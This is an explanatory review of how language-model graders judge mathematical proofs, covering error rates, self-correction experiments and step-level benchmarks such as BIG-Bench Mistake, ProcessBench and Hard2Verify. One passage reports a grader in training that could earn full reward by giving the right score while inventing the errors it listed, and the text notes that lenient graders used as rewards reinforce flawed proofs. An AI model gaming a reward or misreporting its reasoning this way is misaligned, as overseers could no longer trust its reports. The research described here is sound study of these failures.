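# Flawed proofs and reasoning steps that language-model graders accept

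## What a proof grader does and how its mistakes are counted

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof, or some other chain of reasoning, and judges whether it is correct. Researchers also call graders judges, verifiers or critics. They use graders to score new models, pick the best of many attempted proofs and train models to write better ones. Graders sometimes reject correct proofs, but researchers worry more about graders accepting flawed ones. A flawed proof is one that human experts judge invalid because it has a false step, an unjustified step or a missing part.

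A small example dates from early 2025. The first problem of the 2024 Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The official answer, in MAA's *2024 Putnam Solutions* (2026), is n = 1 only, where (1, 2, 2) works. OpenAI's model o3-mini-high reached the same answer by ruling out every n ≥ 2 with an argument that runs roughly like this:

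- Divide out any common factor, so that no number above 1 divides all of a, b and c.
- 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, so 3bⁿ is even, and so b is even.
- Now 4 divides both 3bⁿ and 4cⁿ, so it divides 2aⁿ, and a is even.
- Now 8 divides both 2aⁿ and 3bⁿ, so it divides 4cⁿ, and c is even. All three numbers are even, which is a contradiction.

The last step works for n ≥ 3 but fails for n = 2. If b is 2, then 3b² is 12, which is not divisible by 8, so c may be odd. The case n = 2 needs a separate argument, which remainders modulo 3 provide. The blogger at Lemmata pasted the flawed solution, which o3-mini-high had written, into fresh chats with the same model, presented it as a contestant's work and asked what score it would get. The model gave it full marks in all four runs. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found the flaw in two of its four runs. One proof and eight runs are only anecdotal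 evidence, and the models are old. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) reports that a later DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the same exam.

### Why proofs need graders

Most tests of mathematical ability compare a final answer with a key. The o3-mini-high solution would pass such a test because its answer is right. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, because the task is to show that a given statement is true.

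Human experts can check the proofs, but slowly. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needed over 500 hours of human labour to label 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, or more than two and a half hours each. Research papers take even more work to check. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified at release. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu, who helps to build grading software, concludes that checking has become the laborious step. Formal proofs, which a computer program checks line by line, avoid this problem where they exist, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) required one for every solution to its 68 open problems. However, *QEDBench* (2026) points to the high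 cost of preparing such material at scale.

Fluent writing makes proofs harder to check. Lauren Williams helped organise First Proof, a February 2026 challenge built on ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, she complained that a model will produce a solution 90 percent of the time and "sound confident about it". A bluffed proof is a flawed proof whose wording hides the gap and presents the argument as complete. The term refers only to the text, not to any intent behind it.

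Graders are most visible in benchmarks. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an automatic grader in *AdvancedMathBench* to score every proof that models write for its 245 university-level problems. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) treats grading as a recurring cost of testing any mathematical model and looks for cheaper graders.

Graders also choose among candidate proofs. For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues start with 64 candidates and grade each one 64 times. Their model then rewrites the best-scoring candidates using the objections from grading. The process ends after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 gradings.

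The same kind of grader can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. Shao and colleagues use the grader's score as the reward when they train their proof-writing model. If the grader passes a flawed proof, training makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

Errors can also spread within a single piece of research. Liu describes Danus, a system in which several model "workers" add lemmas to a shared store once a grader has passed them. One run collected 3,157 lemmas, with chains of dependence up to 54 long. A false lemma early in a chain undermines the later ones that depend on it.

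### Four grading tasks

A grader always receives the problem and the proof. It may also receive a reference solution (a known correct proof for comparison) or a marking scheme (a list of what earns or loses points on that problem). Grayzel supplies both. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) supply neither, because a mathematician exploring a new question wouldn't have them.

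The simplest task is to judge a whole proof valid or invalid. Olympiad graders instead give a score, usually from 0 to 7, and many studies ask models to do the same. Researchers often convert these scores back into verdicts, and the cut-off they choose affects what counts as a mistake. Naik and colleagues count only a 7 as valid in their main analysis, then repeat it with 6 counted as valid too. A grader that accepts a 6-point proof is wrong only in the main analysis.

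In other studies, graders judge each step. A step is one numbered unit of a solution, small enough to be right or wrong given what came before. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, can be divided the same way. In *Hard2Verify*, a step fails if it contains a mistake, lacks sufficient support or depends on an earlier mistake, and a solution fails if any of its steps fails. The solutions average about nine steps, so small error rates add up. A grader that wrongly failed 5% of valid steps, independently of one another, would pass an entirely valid nine-step solution only 63% of the time. Some of the graders that Pandit and colleagues test are process reward models, which are trained to give each step a numerical score instead of writing a critique. The researchers use a threshold to turn those scores into verdicts.

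The remaining task is error location, in which the grader names the step where the first error occurs or reports that there is none. This requires more than a verdict, since a grader can correctly reject a flawed solution but point to the wrong step. Some researchers plant errors in correct proofs so that they know the locations in advance. Pandit and colleagues avoid this because planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

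A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* includes a model's proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 confuses two sign conventions for a normal vector. A small correction fixes this, and the experts marked it as recoverable. Step 9 concludes that the circle gives the minimum because it is the only stationary curve, meaning the only one whose perimeter does not change to first order under small deformations that preserve the area. Any minimum must be stationary, but the conclusion does not follow unless a minimum exists, which the proof never shows. The experts marked this error as fatal. A grader that rejected the proof over step 5 alone would reach the correct verdict but miss the fatal error.

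Kong and colleagues measured the effect of counting a grader's reasons by having another model compare them with the experts' notes. That comparison is much easier than grading from scratch, and the comparing model's judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time. Across eleven model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average score for rejecting flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points when reasons counted. A rejection that missed the fatal step still earned half credit, so the drop understates how often the reasons were deficient.

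Training can encourage the same fault. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their grader for scoring proofs close to the expert's score, using the formula 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grader's score and s is the expert's. They saw that a grader could give a flawed proof the correct low score, invent the errors it listed and still receive the full reward. So they trained another model to check whether the listed errors were real, and made the reward depend on that check too.

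### The two error rates

A false acceptance occurs when a grader passes a flawed proof or step. A false rejection occurs when it fails a valid one. Two rates describe a grader's record:

- The valid-pass rate is the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts. Whatever is missing from 100% is false rejection.
- The flaw-catch rate is the share of flawed proofs that the grader rejects. Whatever is missing from 100% is false acceptance.

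Papers use conflicting names for these quantities. Kong and colleagues, Shao and colleagues and Liu treat "valid" as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a flawed proof that the grader accepted. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, defines the term the same way. Naik and colleagues use the opposite convention, so when they report that small models have high false negative rates, they mean that small models accept too many flawed proofs. Someone who compared raw figures across the two conventions would mistake lenient graders for strict ones.

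| What it measures | Name when "positive" means valid (Kong and colleagues, Liu) | Name in Naik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs that the grader accepts | false positives | false negatives |
| Valid proofs that the grader rejects | false negatives | false positives |
| Valid-pass rate | true positive rate (TPR) | true negative rate (TNR) |
| Flaw-catch rate | true negative rate (TNR) | true positive rate (TPR) |

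Many studies combine the two rates into one number. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary average. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × (valid-pass rate × flaw-catch rate) ÷ (valid-pass rate + flaw-catch rate)

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 come out the same under either naming convention, since they treat the two rates alike. They differ when a grader is lopsided. A grader that accepts everything has a valid-pass rate of 100% and a flaw-catch rate of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% but its balanced F1 is 0. Real graders come close to this. On the steps in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had a balanced accuracy of 56% and a balanced F1 of only 25%, which together imply that it passed about 98% of the valid steps and caught about 14% of the flawed ones. Balanced F1 differs from the ordinary F1 score common in machine learning, which uses precision,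 the share of accepted items that are valid, in place of the flaw-catch rate.

A single average still doesn't show whether a grader errs more by accepting flawed proofs or by rejecting correct ones, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Liu describes another measure, which sets a tolerable rate of false rejection, say 5%, and counts how many flawed proofs a grader can catch within that limit. This suits a mathematician who wants a strict referee but will stop reading the reports if too many objections are spurious.

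### When valid proofs are rare

The two rates describe the grader. A user who receives an accepted proof wants to know something else, namely how likely it is to be valid, and that depends also on what people submit. If v is the share of submissions that are valid, p the valid-pass rate and c the flaw-catch rate, then

share of accepted proofs that are valid = v·p ÷ (v·p + (1 − v)(1 − c))

A grader that passes 90% of valid proofs and catches 60% of flawed ones will accept 18 valid proofs and 32 flawed ones from 100 submissions of which 20 are valid. Only 36% of the proofs it accepts are valid. If 80 of the 100 submissions are valid instead, it accepts 72 valid proofs and 8 flawed ones, so 90% of the proofs it accepts are valid. Its balanced F1 is 72% in both cases.

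Precision on a benchmark therefore depends on that benchmark's mix of valid and flawed proofs. Grayzel reports a precision of 0.855 for a rule that accepts an olympiad proof only if three inexpensive graders all pass it. That figure would be lower on a set with a smaller share of valid proofs, even if the graders' rates of accepting valid and flawed proofs stayed the same.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. Suppose that 5% of submissions are valid and that a grader's valid-pass rate and flaw-catch rate are both 90%. Its accuracy is also 90%, but out of 1,000 submissions it accepts 45 valid proofs and 95 flawed ones, so about two thirds of the proofs it accepts are flawed. Its accuracy is still high because 855 of its 900 correct verdicts are rejections of flawed proofs.

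Valid proofs can be even rarer on open research problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with human experts evaluating the results. The project counted 13 problems as addressed, and for eight of them the model had found an existing solution in the literature. Suppose, as a rough guide, that 13 of 700 submitted proofs are valid. The grader that accepts 90% of valid proofs and catches 60% of flawed ones would accept about 12 valid proofs and about 275 flawed ones. If it caught 99% of flawed proofs instead, it would still accept about seven.

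## Experiments that separate finding an error from fixing it

The first systematic tests of error finding grew out of work on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and revises it. Several early papers reported that this raised accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of those experiments and found that the gains depended on access to the answer key. The earlier researchers had checked each answer against the key and stopped the revision once the answer was right, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

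With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, two rounds of review lowered accuracy to 74.7% for GPT-3.5, from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answers. They concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". A later survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), likewise found that self-correction works on tasks where reliable outside feedback is available.

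A model that fails to correct itself may not find the error, or may find it but be unable to fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) set out to test the two abilities separately.

### BIG-Bench Mistake

The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset contains 2,186 chains of thought, or "traces", that Google's model PaLM 2 wrote one step at a time. The traces cover five simple tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets correctly (Dyck languages). PaLM 2 did badly on these tasks, and recognising its mistakes takes no expertise. Each trace is labelled with the step where the first error occurs, or as having no error.

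In one word-sorting trace, the words are "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The trace runs roughly like this:

- Thought 1 looks up the first letters: h, p, p and c.
- Thought 2 puts "credulity" first and "hypochlorite" second, and leaves the two p-words undecided.
- Thought 3 looks up the second letters of the p-words: o for "ponderosa" and h for "phone".
- Thought 4 puts "phone" before "ponderosa" and gives the combined order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa". This is the error, because "hypochlorite" has disappeared.
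- Thought 5 gives the answer as "credulity", "hypochlorite", "phone", "ponderosa".

The final answer is right because Thought 5 restores the missing word without comment. Checking only the answer would therefore miss the error, which a check of the steps should catch. Such cases were common in some tasks. In logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 traces with right answers contained an error.

For four of the tasks, at least three people read each trace and stopped at the first error. They worked from written guidelines and had no special expertise. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A program labelled the bracket traces by comparing them with the correct steps.

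Tyen and colleagues then asked five models for the location of the first error and counted only exact matches. Every prompt included three worked examples. They tried three methods:

- **Whole trace:** the model reads everything and replies with a step number, or with "No" if it finds no error.
- **Step by step:** the model judges each step in a separate call, seeing only the trace up to that point. The first step it rejects counts as its answer.
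- **Step by step with reasoning:** the calls are the same, but the model writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

GPT-4 had the best overall score, 52.87%, when it judged traces step by step. It scored 43.40% when it also reasoned about each step, and 39.80% when it judged whole traces. No model other than GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo reached 25% with any method. Some of the weaker models failed mainly by accepting flawed traces. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whole word-sorting traces, it was right about every error-free trace but located none of the errors in the others, as would be expected of a grader that passes almost everything.

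Checking each step caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. On bracket traces without errors, GPT-4 correctly reported no error 98% of the time when it read the whole trace, 79% when it judged step by step, and 14% when it reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every call carries some chance of a false alarm, so more calls and longer outputs produce more of them. Bracket traces average 24.5 steps, so even a small chance per call adds up. The overall scores understate this problem because most traces in the dataset contain an error.

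The models were not much better at using errors to predict whether the final answer was right. GPT-4's step-by-step judgments had weighted F1 scores between 76 and 86, depending on the task, while calling every trace wrong would have scored 78.

### Resampling from a known error

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues gave away the location of the error. PaLM 2 did all the correcting, on traces it had written itself. The procedure, which they call backtracking, works like this:

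1. PaLM 2 writes a trace at temperature 0, a setting at which it always chooses the most likely next word.
2. The researchers look up the first error and delete that step and everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes the missing step again from the same prompt and the surviving steps. The temperature is now 1, which lets less likely continuations through. It has up to eight tries to produce something different from the deleted step.
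4. PaLM 2 continues from the new step to a final answer, again at temperature 0.

In the word-sorting example, Thoughts 1 to 3 stay unchanged. A correct new Thought 4 would list all four words, and Thought 5 would repeat them as the answer. The original answer was already right, so this trace could only keep the score the same or lower it.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen locations. The table gives the results as percentages of the traces that originally had wrong or right answers.

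| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
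| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Knowing the error's location roughly doubled the number of fixes in four tasks and more than tripled it for brackets, where a random choice among two dozen steps rarely hits the error. Random cuts still fixed between 5% and 22% of the wrong traces, and some of them must have landed before the error and removed it by luck. The losses are less certain than the gains because few traces had right answers initially. The 11.1% for word sorting is five traces out of 45.

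### Whether PaLM 2 could really correct errors

The claim that models "can correct" errors overstates these results. Even when PaLM 2 was given the true location of the error, 56% to 82% of the wrong traces stayed wrong, depending on the task. Averaged over the five tasks, it fixed 28% of them. With its best prompting method, it located the first error, or correctly reported none, in 25% of traces. The two figures measure different things and have different chance levels, but they give little support to the idea that PaLM 2 is good at fixing errors and bad at finding them. GPT-4, which was best at finding errors, was not used in the correction experiments.

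PaLM 2 also received no explanation of the error. It only tried again from a sound starting point. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising", since resampling needs only the abilities that produced the first attempt. On this reading, the experiment shows that many of PaLM 2's errors were slips it would not make every time, but not that it could understand a mistake and repair it. This matters for proofs because the fault may lie in the whole approach, in which case rewriting one step may not help.

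The sample also makes backtracking look more useful than it would often be. The researchers chose the traces so that about 85% of the answers were wrong, which left few right answers for backtracking to spoil. For the task of tracking shuffled objects, they calculate that backtracking would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. If backtracking corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, it would start to do harm once the model was right about 87% of the time.

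### How accurate an error finder needs to be

In practice nobody has perfect labels, so Tyen and colleagues simulated imperfect ones. To imitate a finder that is right 60% of the time, for example, they used the true location for 60% of the traces and a random wrong location for the rest, drawn in proportions that matched the dataset. For most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers fixed exceeded the percentage of right answers broken once the finder was about 60 to 70% accurate.

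That threshold is only a rough guide. The two percentages refer to different groups of traces, so the net effect depends on how often the model was right at the start. Real finders also don't miss at random. A finder that picks a step too early discards some valid work but still removes the error, while one that picks a step too late leaves the error in place.

The researchers then trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to judge individual steps. They tested it on each of five tasks after training it on the other four. Its accuracy ranged from 6% on logical deduction to 38% on tracking shuffled objects, well short of the threshold. It beat the larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks when the larger model read whole traces, but on only three when the larger model used its best prompting method for each task.

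### Reference solutions and corrected solutions

A grader with a correct solution at hand has less to work out, so it might find errors more easily. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this on 1,002 wrong attempts at grade-school problems from the VtG dataset and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. Every solution contained an error, and the models had to name the step where the first one occurred, so the study can't show how often they would have accepted a flawed solution.

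Each model worked under three conditions. In the first it saw only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second it also saw the reference solution. In the third it used the reference to correct the wrong solution, changing only what it needed to, and then compared the original with the corrected version.

| Model | VtG: no reference | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
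|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The reference helped most models, but even the best of them then misplaced more than a third of the errors in VtG and half of those in PRM800K. One difficulty is that a reference may use a different method from the student's. In one problem, the student introduced an unknown x and took six steps, while the reference calculated the answer directly in three, and no line matched until the student's fourth step. A corrected version keeps the student's method, so the first important difference between the two texts should mark the error. Using corrected versions brought GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B a further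 gain of about six to eight percentage points on PRM800K, but little on VtG.

This reverses the order that Tyen and colleagues assumed. The model first corrects the solution using the reference, then uses the correction to find the error, so the method depends on a good correction. Qwen2.5-Math, a model tuned for solving problems, often left the first error in place and added false deductions later to make the answer match the reference. In one case it did this even though it could get the same step right when solving the problem on its own. Human checkers judged about 70% of its corrections sound, compared with at least 93% for each of the other models.

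*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) also suggests that having the right solution differs from knowing what is wrong with a flawed one. Researchers had a model score solutions word by word while it could see either a reference solution or a critique, and looked at which words it would have preferred after an error. With the critique, words such as "Wait" and "However" were two to three times as likely after an error as at comparison points without one, but with the reference solution they were no more likely. On ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have labelled the errors, the model's scores singled out the faulty step when it had a critique but not when it had the reference solution.

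### Reasoning models and the gap between finding and fixing

Tyen and colleagues tested models that answered quickly or reasoned only briefly. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested several of them on BIG-Bench Mistake. The table compares GPT-4 with two of OpenAI's reasoning models from 2025, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the stronger o3.

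| Task | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Dyck languages | 17.1% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

The gap has narrowed considerably on these tasks. o3 averages about 84%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 on whole traces and 53% for GPT-4 at its best. In four tasks o3 is well above the 60 to 70% that the earlier simulation suggested was enough for useful backtracking, and in word sorting it is within that range. GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt and the reasoning models had none, so the difference in prompts probably doesn't favor the reasoning models. But the dataset has been public for years, and some of it may have been in their training data.

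Reasoning training did not help every model equally. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 scored 25.0% on logical deduction and 29.2% on word sorting, both below GPT-4's scores. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B allow a closer comparison. The version that reasons at length scored 50.8% on word sorting and the other scored 2.8%, but both scored about 76% on arithmetic.

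These tasks are still artificial, as Tyen and colleagues acknowledged about their own dataset. Finding a dropped word in a sorted list is much easier than finding an unjustified step in a competition proof, the kind of error that *Hard2Verify* tests.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors they can recognise. Tsui took solutions with known errors and presented each one twice, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. Tsui then counted how often the model reached the right final answer, which requires both noticing the error and fixing it.

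On grade-school problems with planted errors, fourteen open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was presented as the user's, but only 18% of the time when it was presented as their own. Tsui calls the proportional drop the "self-correction blind spot" and puts its average across models and datasets at 64.5%. The same pattern appeared on traces from BIG-Bench Mistake, where Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected almost all the shuffled-object errors in a user's message but about 10% of them in its own reply.

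Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which in several common datasets almost never show a writer making a mistake and correcting it. Reasoning models learn from text full of such corrections, and their blind spot was small or negative. Von Recum and colleagues report results that fit this account. They inserted false steps and invented facts into the reasoning of nine open reasoning models, on problems that all nine could solve. The models usually recovered, often after writing something like "Wait, no". When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in another style, the models expressed less doubt and gave fewer right answers.

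The blind spot can't explain the low scores that Tyen and colleagues found or the full marks that o3-mini-high gave its own flawed Putnam solution, because in both cases the models read the reasoning as input.

Planted errors are also a poor guide to the errors that models make themselves. When Tsui showed three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters their own errors as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct some of the rest.

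Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of models that had learned from R1. In 55 to 78% of cases on grade-school problems, the reasoning ended in a wrong result but the final answer was right. The models openly corrected the planted error less than 6% of the time. So a model can recover from an error without stating where it was, which would be little use in a grader's report. Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes recoveries from ordinary answers, and strengthening it made the models better at identifying mistakes.

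The models recovered less often from their own errors than from planted ones. When their reasoning went wrong without interference, the final answer was wrong about 90% of the time or more. A likely reason is that a planted error conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written, while its own error does not.

### Judging whether there is an error at all

Giving a model the location of an error also tells it that an error exists. Later researchers have separated the two. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on their own wrong answers to grade-school problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet they corrected similar shares, 27% and 29%. Li concludes that detection does not predict correction. However, the test included no right answers, so GPT-3.5's high figure may partly reflect a tendency to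 call any answer wrong.

Li also gave the models hints about where the error was, which lowered the correction rate to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. For the third model, from DeepSeek, fixes rose from five to eight out of 30, although the paper's abstract reports that hints hurt every model. The hints came from the models themselves and could be wrong, so the result suggests that giving a model a wrong location can be worse than giving it none. This doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues' finding that true locations help.

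Samanta and colleagues provide the fullest test of finding and fixing errors as separate abilities, using eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. A model writes its solution one step at a time. If the answer is wrong, the model names its first faulty step, and a program cuts the solution there and has the model continue. When the researchers supplied the verdict that the answer was wrong, the procedure gave what they call a self-correction lift of 15 to 31%. Cuts that removed the first error led to a correct answer 2.7 times as often as cuts that left it in. Larger models placed the cut more precisely. The researchers judged the cuts against the consensus of three Claude models, not human labels, and all three agreed only 68% of the time.

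Without the supplied verdict, the models had to decide which answers needed work. Across all such decisions, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and left 74.9% of right ones alone, which is equivalent to a false acceptance rate of about 24% and a false rejection rate of about 25%. The procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. Samanta and colleagues identify the decision about which answers need work as the remaining bottleneck. Over repeated rounds, the models flagged a growing share of the wrong answers still under review but became much worse at recognising the right ones.

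## Tests of whether models can find the wrong step

BIG-Bench Mistake marks the first error in solutions to simple puzzles. Newer test sets do the same for mathematics, where labelling requires experts. Researchers divide solutions into steps, have experts judge each step, and count how often a grader agrees with the experts.

### Labelling rules

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give the example of a problem that asks which whole number n from 0 to 180 satisfies cos n° = cos 568°. A model's solution begins roughly like this:

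- Step 1 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 2 subtracts 360° and gets cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 3 claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The claim is false, because cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ.
- Step 4 uses the true fact that cos(−θ) = cos θ to get cos 28°.

The right answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°). Step 3 is wrong under any rule. Step 4 is harder to classify because it applies a true fact to a wrong value, and there are several ways to label it:

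- **First error only.** The experts name step 3 and leave step 4 unlabelled. ProcessBench uses this rule because Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of later steps debatable.
- **Every step, with errors carried forward.** Step 4 passes because it follows correctly from step 3. Examiners often give marks this way.
- **Every step, with dependence counted as an error.** Step 4 fails because it rests on step 3. Hard2Verify uses this rule.

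Some researchers turn a first-error label into labels for the whole solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats any opening part of a solution as wrong if it contains an error, so every opening part that extends past the first error is wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts all steps after the first error as incorrect, but acknowledges that this may not match the actual reasoning. If a proof treats two separate cases and makes a mistake in the first, this convention would mark a valid treatment of the second as incorrect, while Hard2Verify would mark it as correct.

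### PRM800K and ProcessBench

PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, made step labels popular. People judged the steps of a model's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and many researchers have used the labels to train process reward models. PRM800K is less useful for testing whether models can find errors. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in its test data, all by one model, because the others stop at the first error.

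ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The models put line breaks in different places, so the researchers removed the breaks and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, divide the text into steps again. Experts with doctoral-level training then looked for the first error in each solution. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

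Zheng and colleagues had three experts judge each solution in ProcessBench, and added up to two more if the first three disagreed. They kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer, and discarded about 30%. They note that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard ones, so ProcessBench is probably easier than an unfiltered sample. Even among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level source, the first three experts all agreed on only 48%.

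A grader gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the exact step that is wrong, and for a valid one only if it reports no error. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the best balanced F1, 87.9. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best existing process reward model scored 42.1, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. They attribute the difference partly to automatic labels, which rate a step by how often it leads to the right final answer and so can reward a wrong step.

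### Hard2Verify

Only about 10% of the problems in ProcessBench are open-ended, and fairly weak models wrote the solutions. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify, released in October 2025, to test graders on stronger models' attempts at harder problems. They took 80 problems made public in 2024 or 2025 from ten competitions, including 39 from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad and 12 from the Putnam Competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted the problems. The researchers removed garbled solutions and those that packed too much into a few steps, which left 200.

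The 52 annotators worked from the official solutions and could use software, including language models. They spent an average of 90 minutes on the first judgment of each solution and 63 minutes on review. They passed 1,080 steps and failed 780. If a proof omitted a whole case, no single step contained the error, so they were instructed to fail the concluding step.

The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no flawed step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

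Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on three tasks. In the first, the model judged every step of a solution. In the second, the researchers used those verdicts to pass or fail the whole solution. In the third, they asked the model directly for the first faulty step. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Valid steps passed | Flawed steps caught | Balanced F1: steps | Balanced F1: whole solutions | Balanced F1: error location |
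|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

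GPT-5's score fell from 85.8 for step verdicts to 69.7 for error location. Its step verdicts led it to reject 94% of flawed solutions, but when asked for the first faulty step, it named the right one in only 63% of them. To locate the first error, a grader must pass every earlier step and then catch the error. If it passes 94% of valid steps and catches 79% of flawed ones, and its verdicts are independent, it will correctly locate a first error in the fourth step only about 66% of the time.

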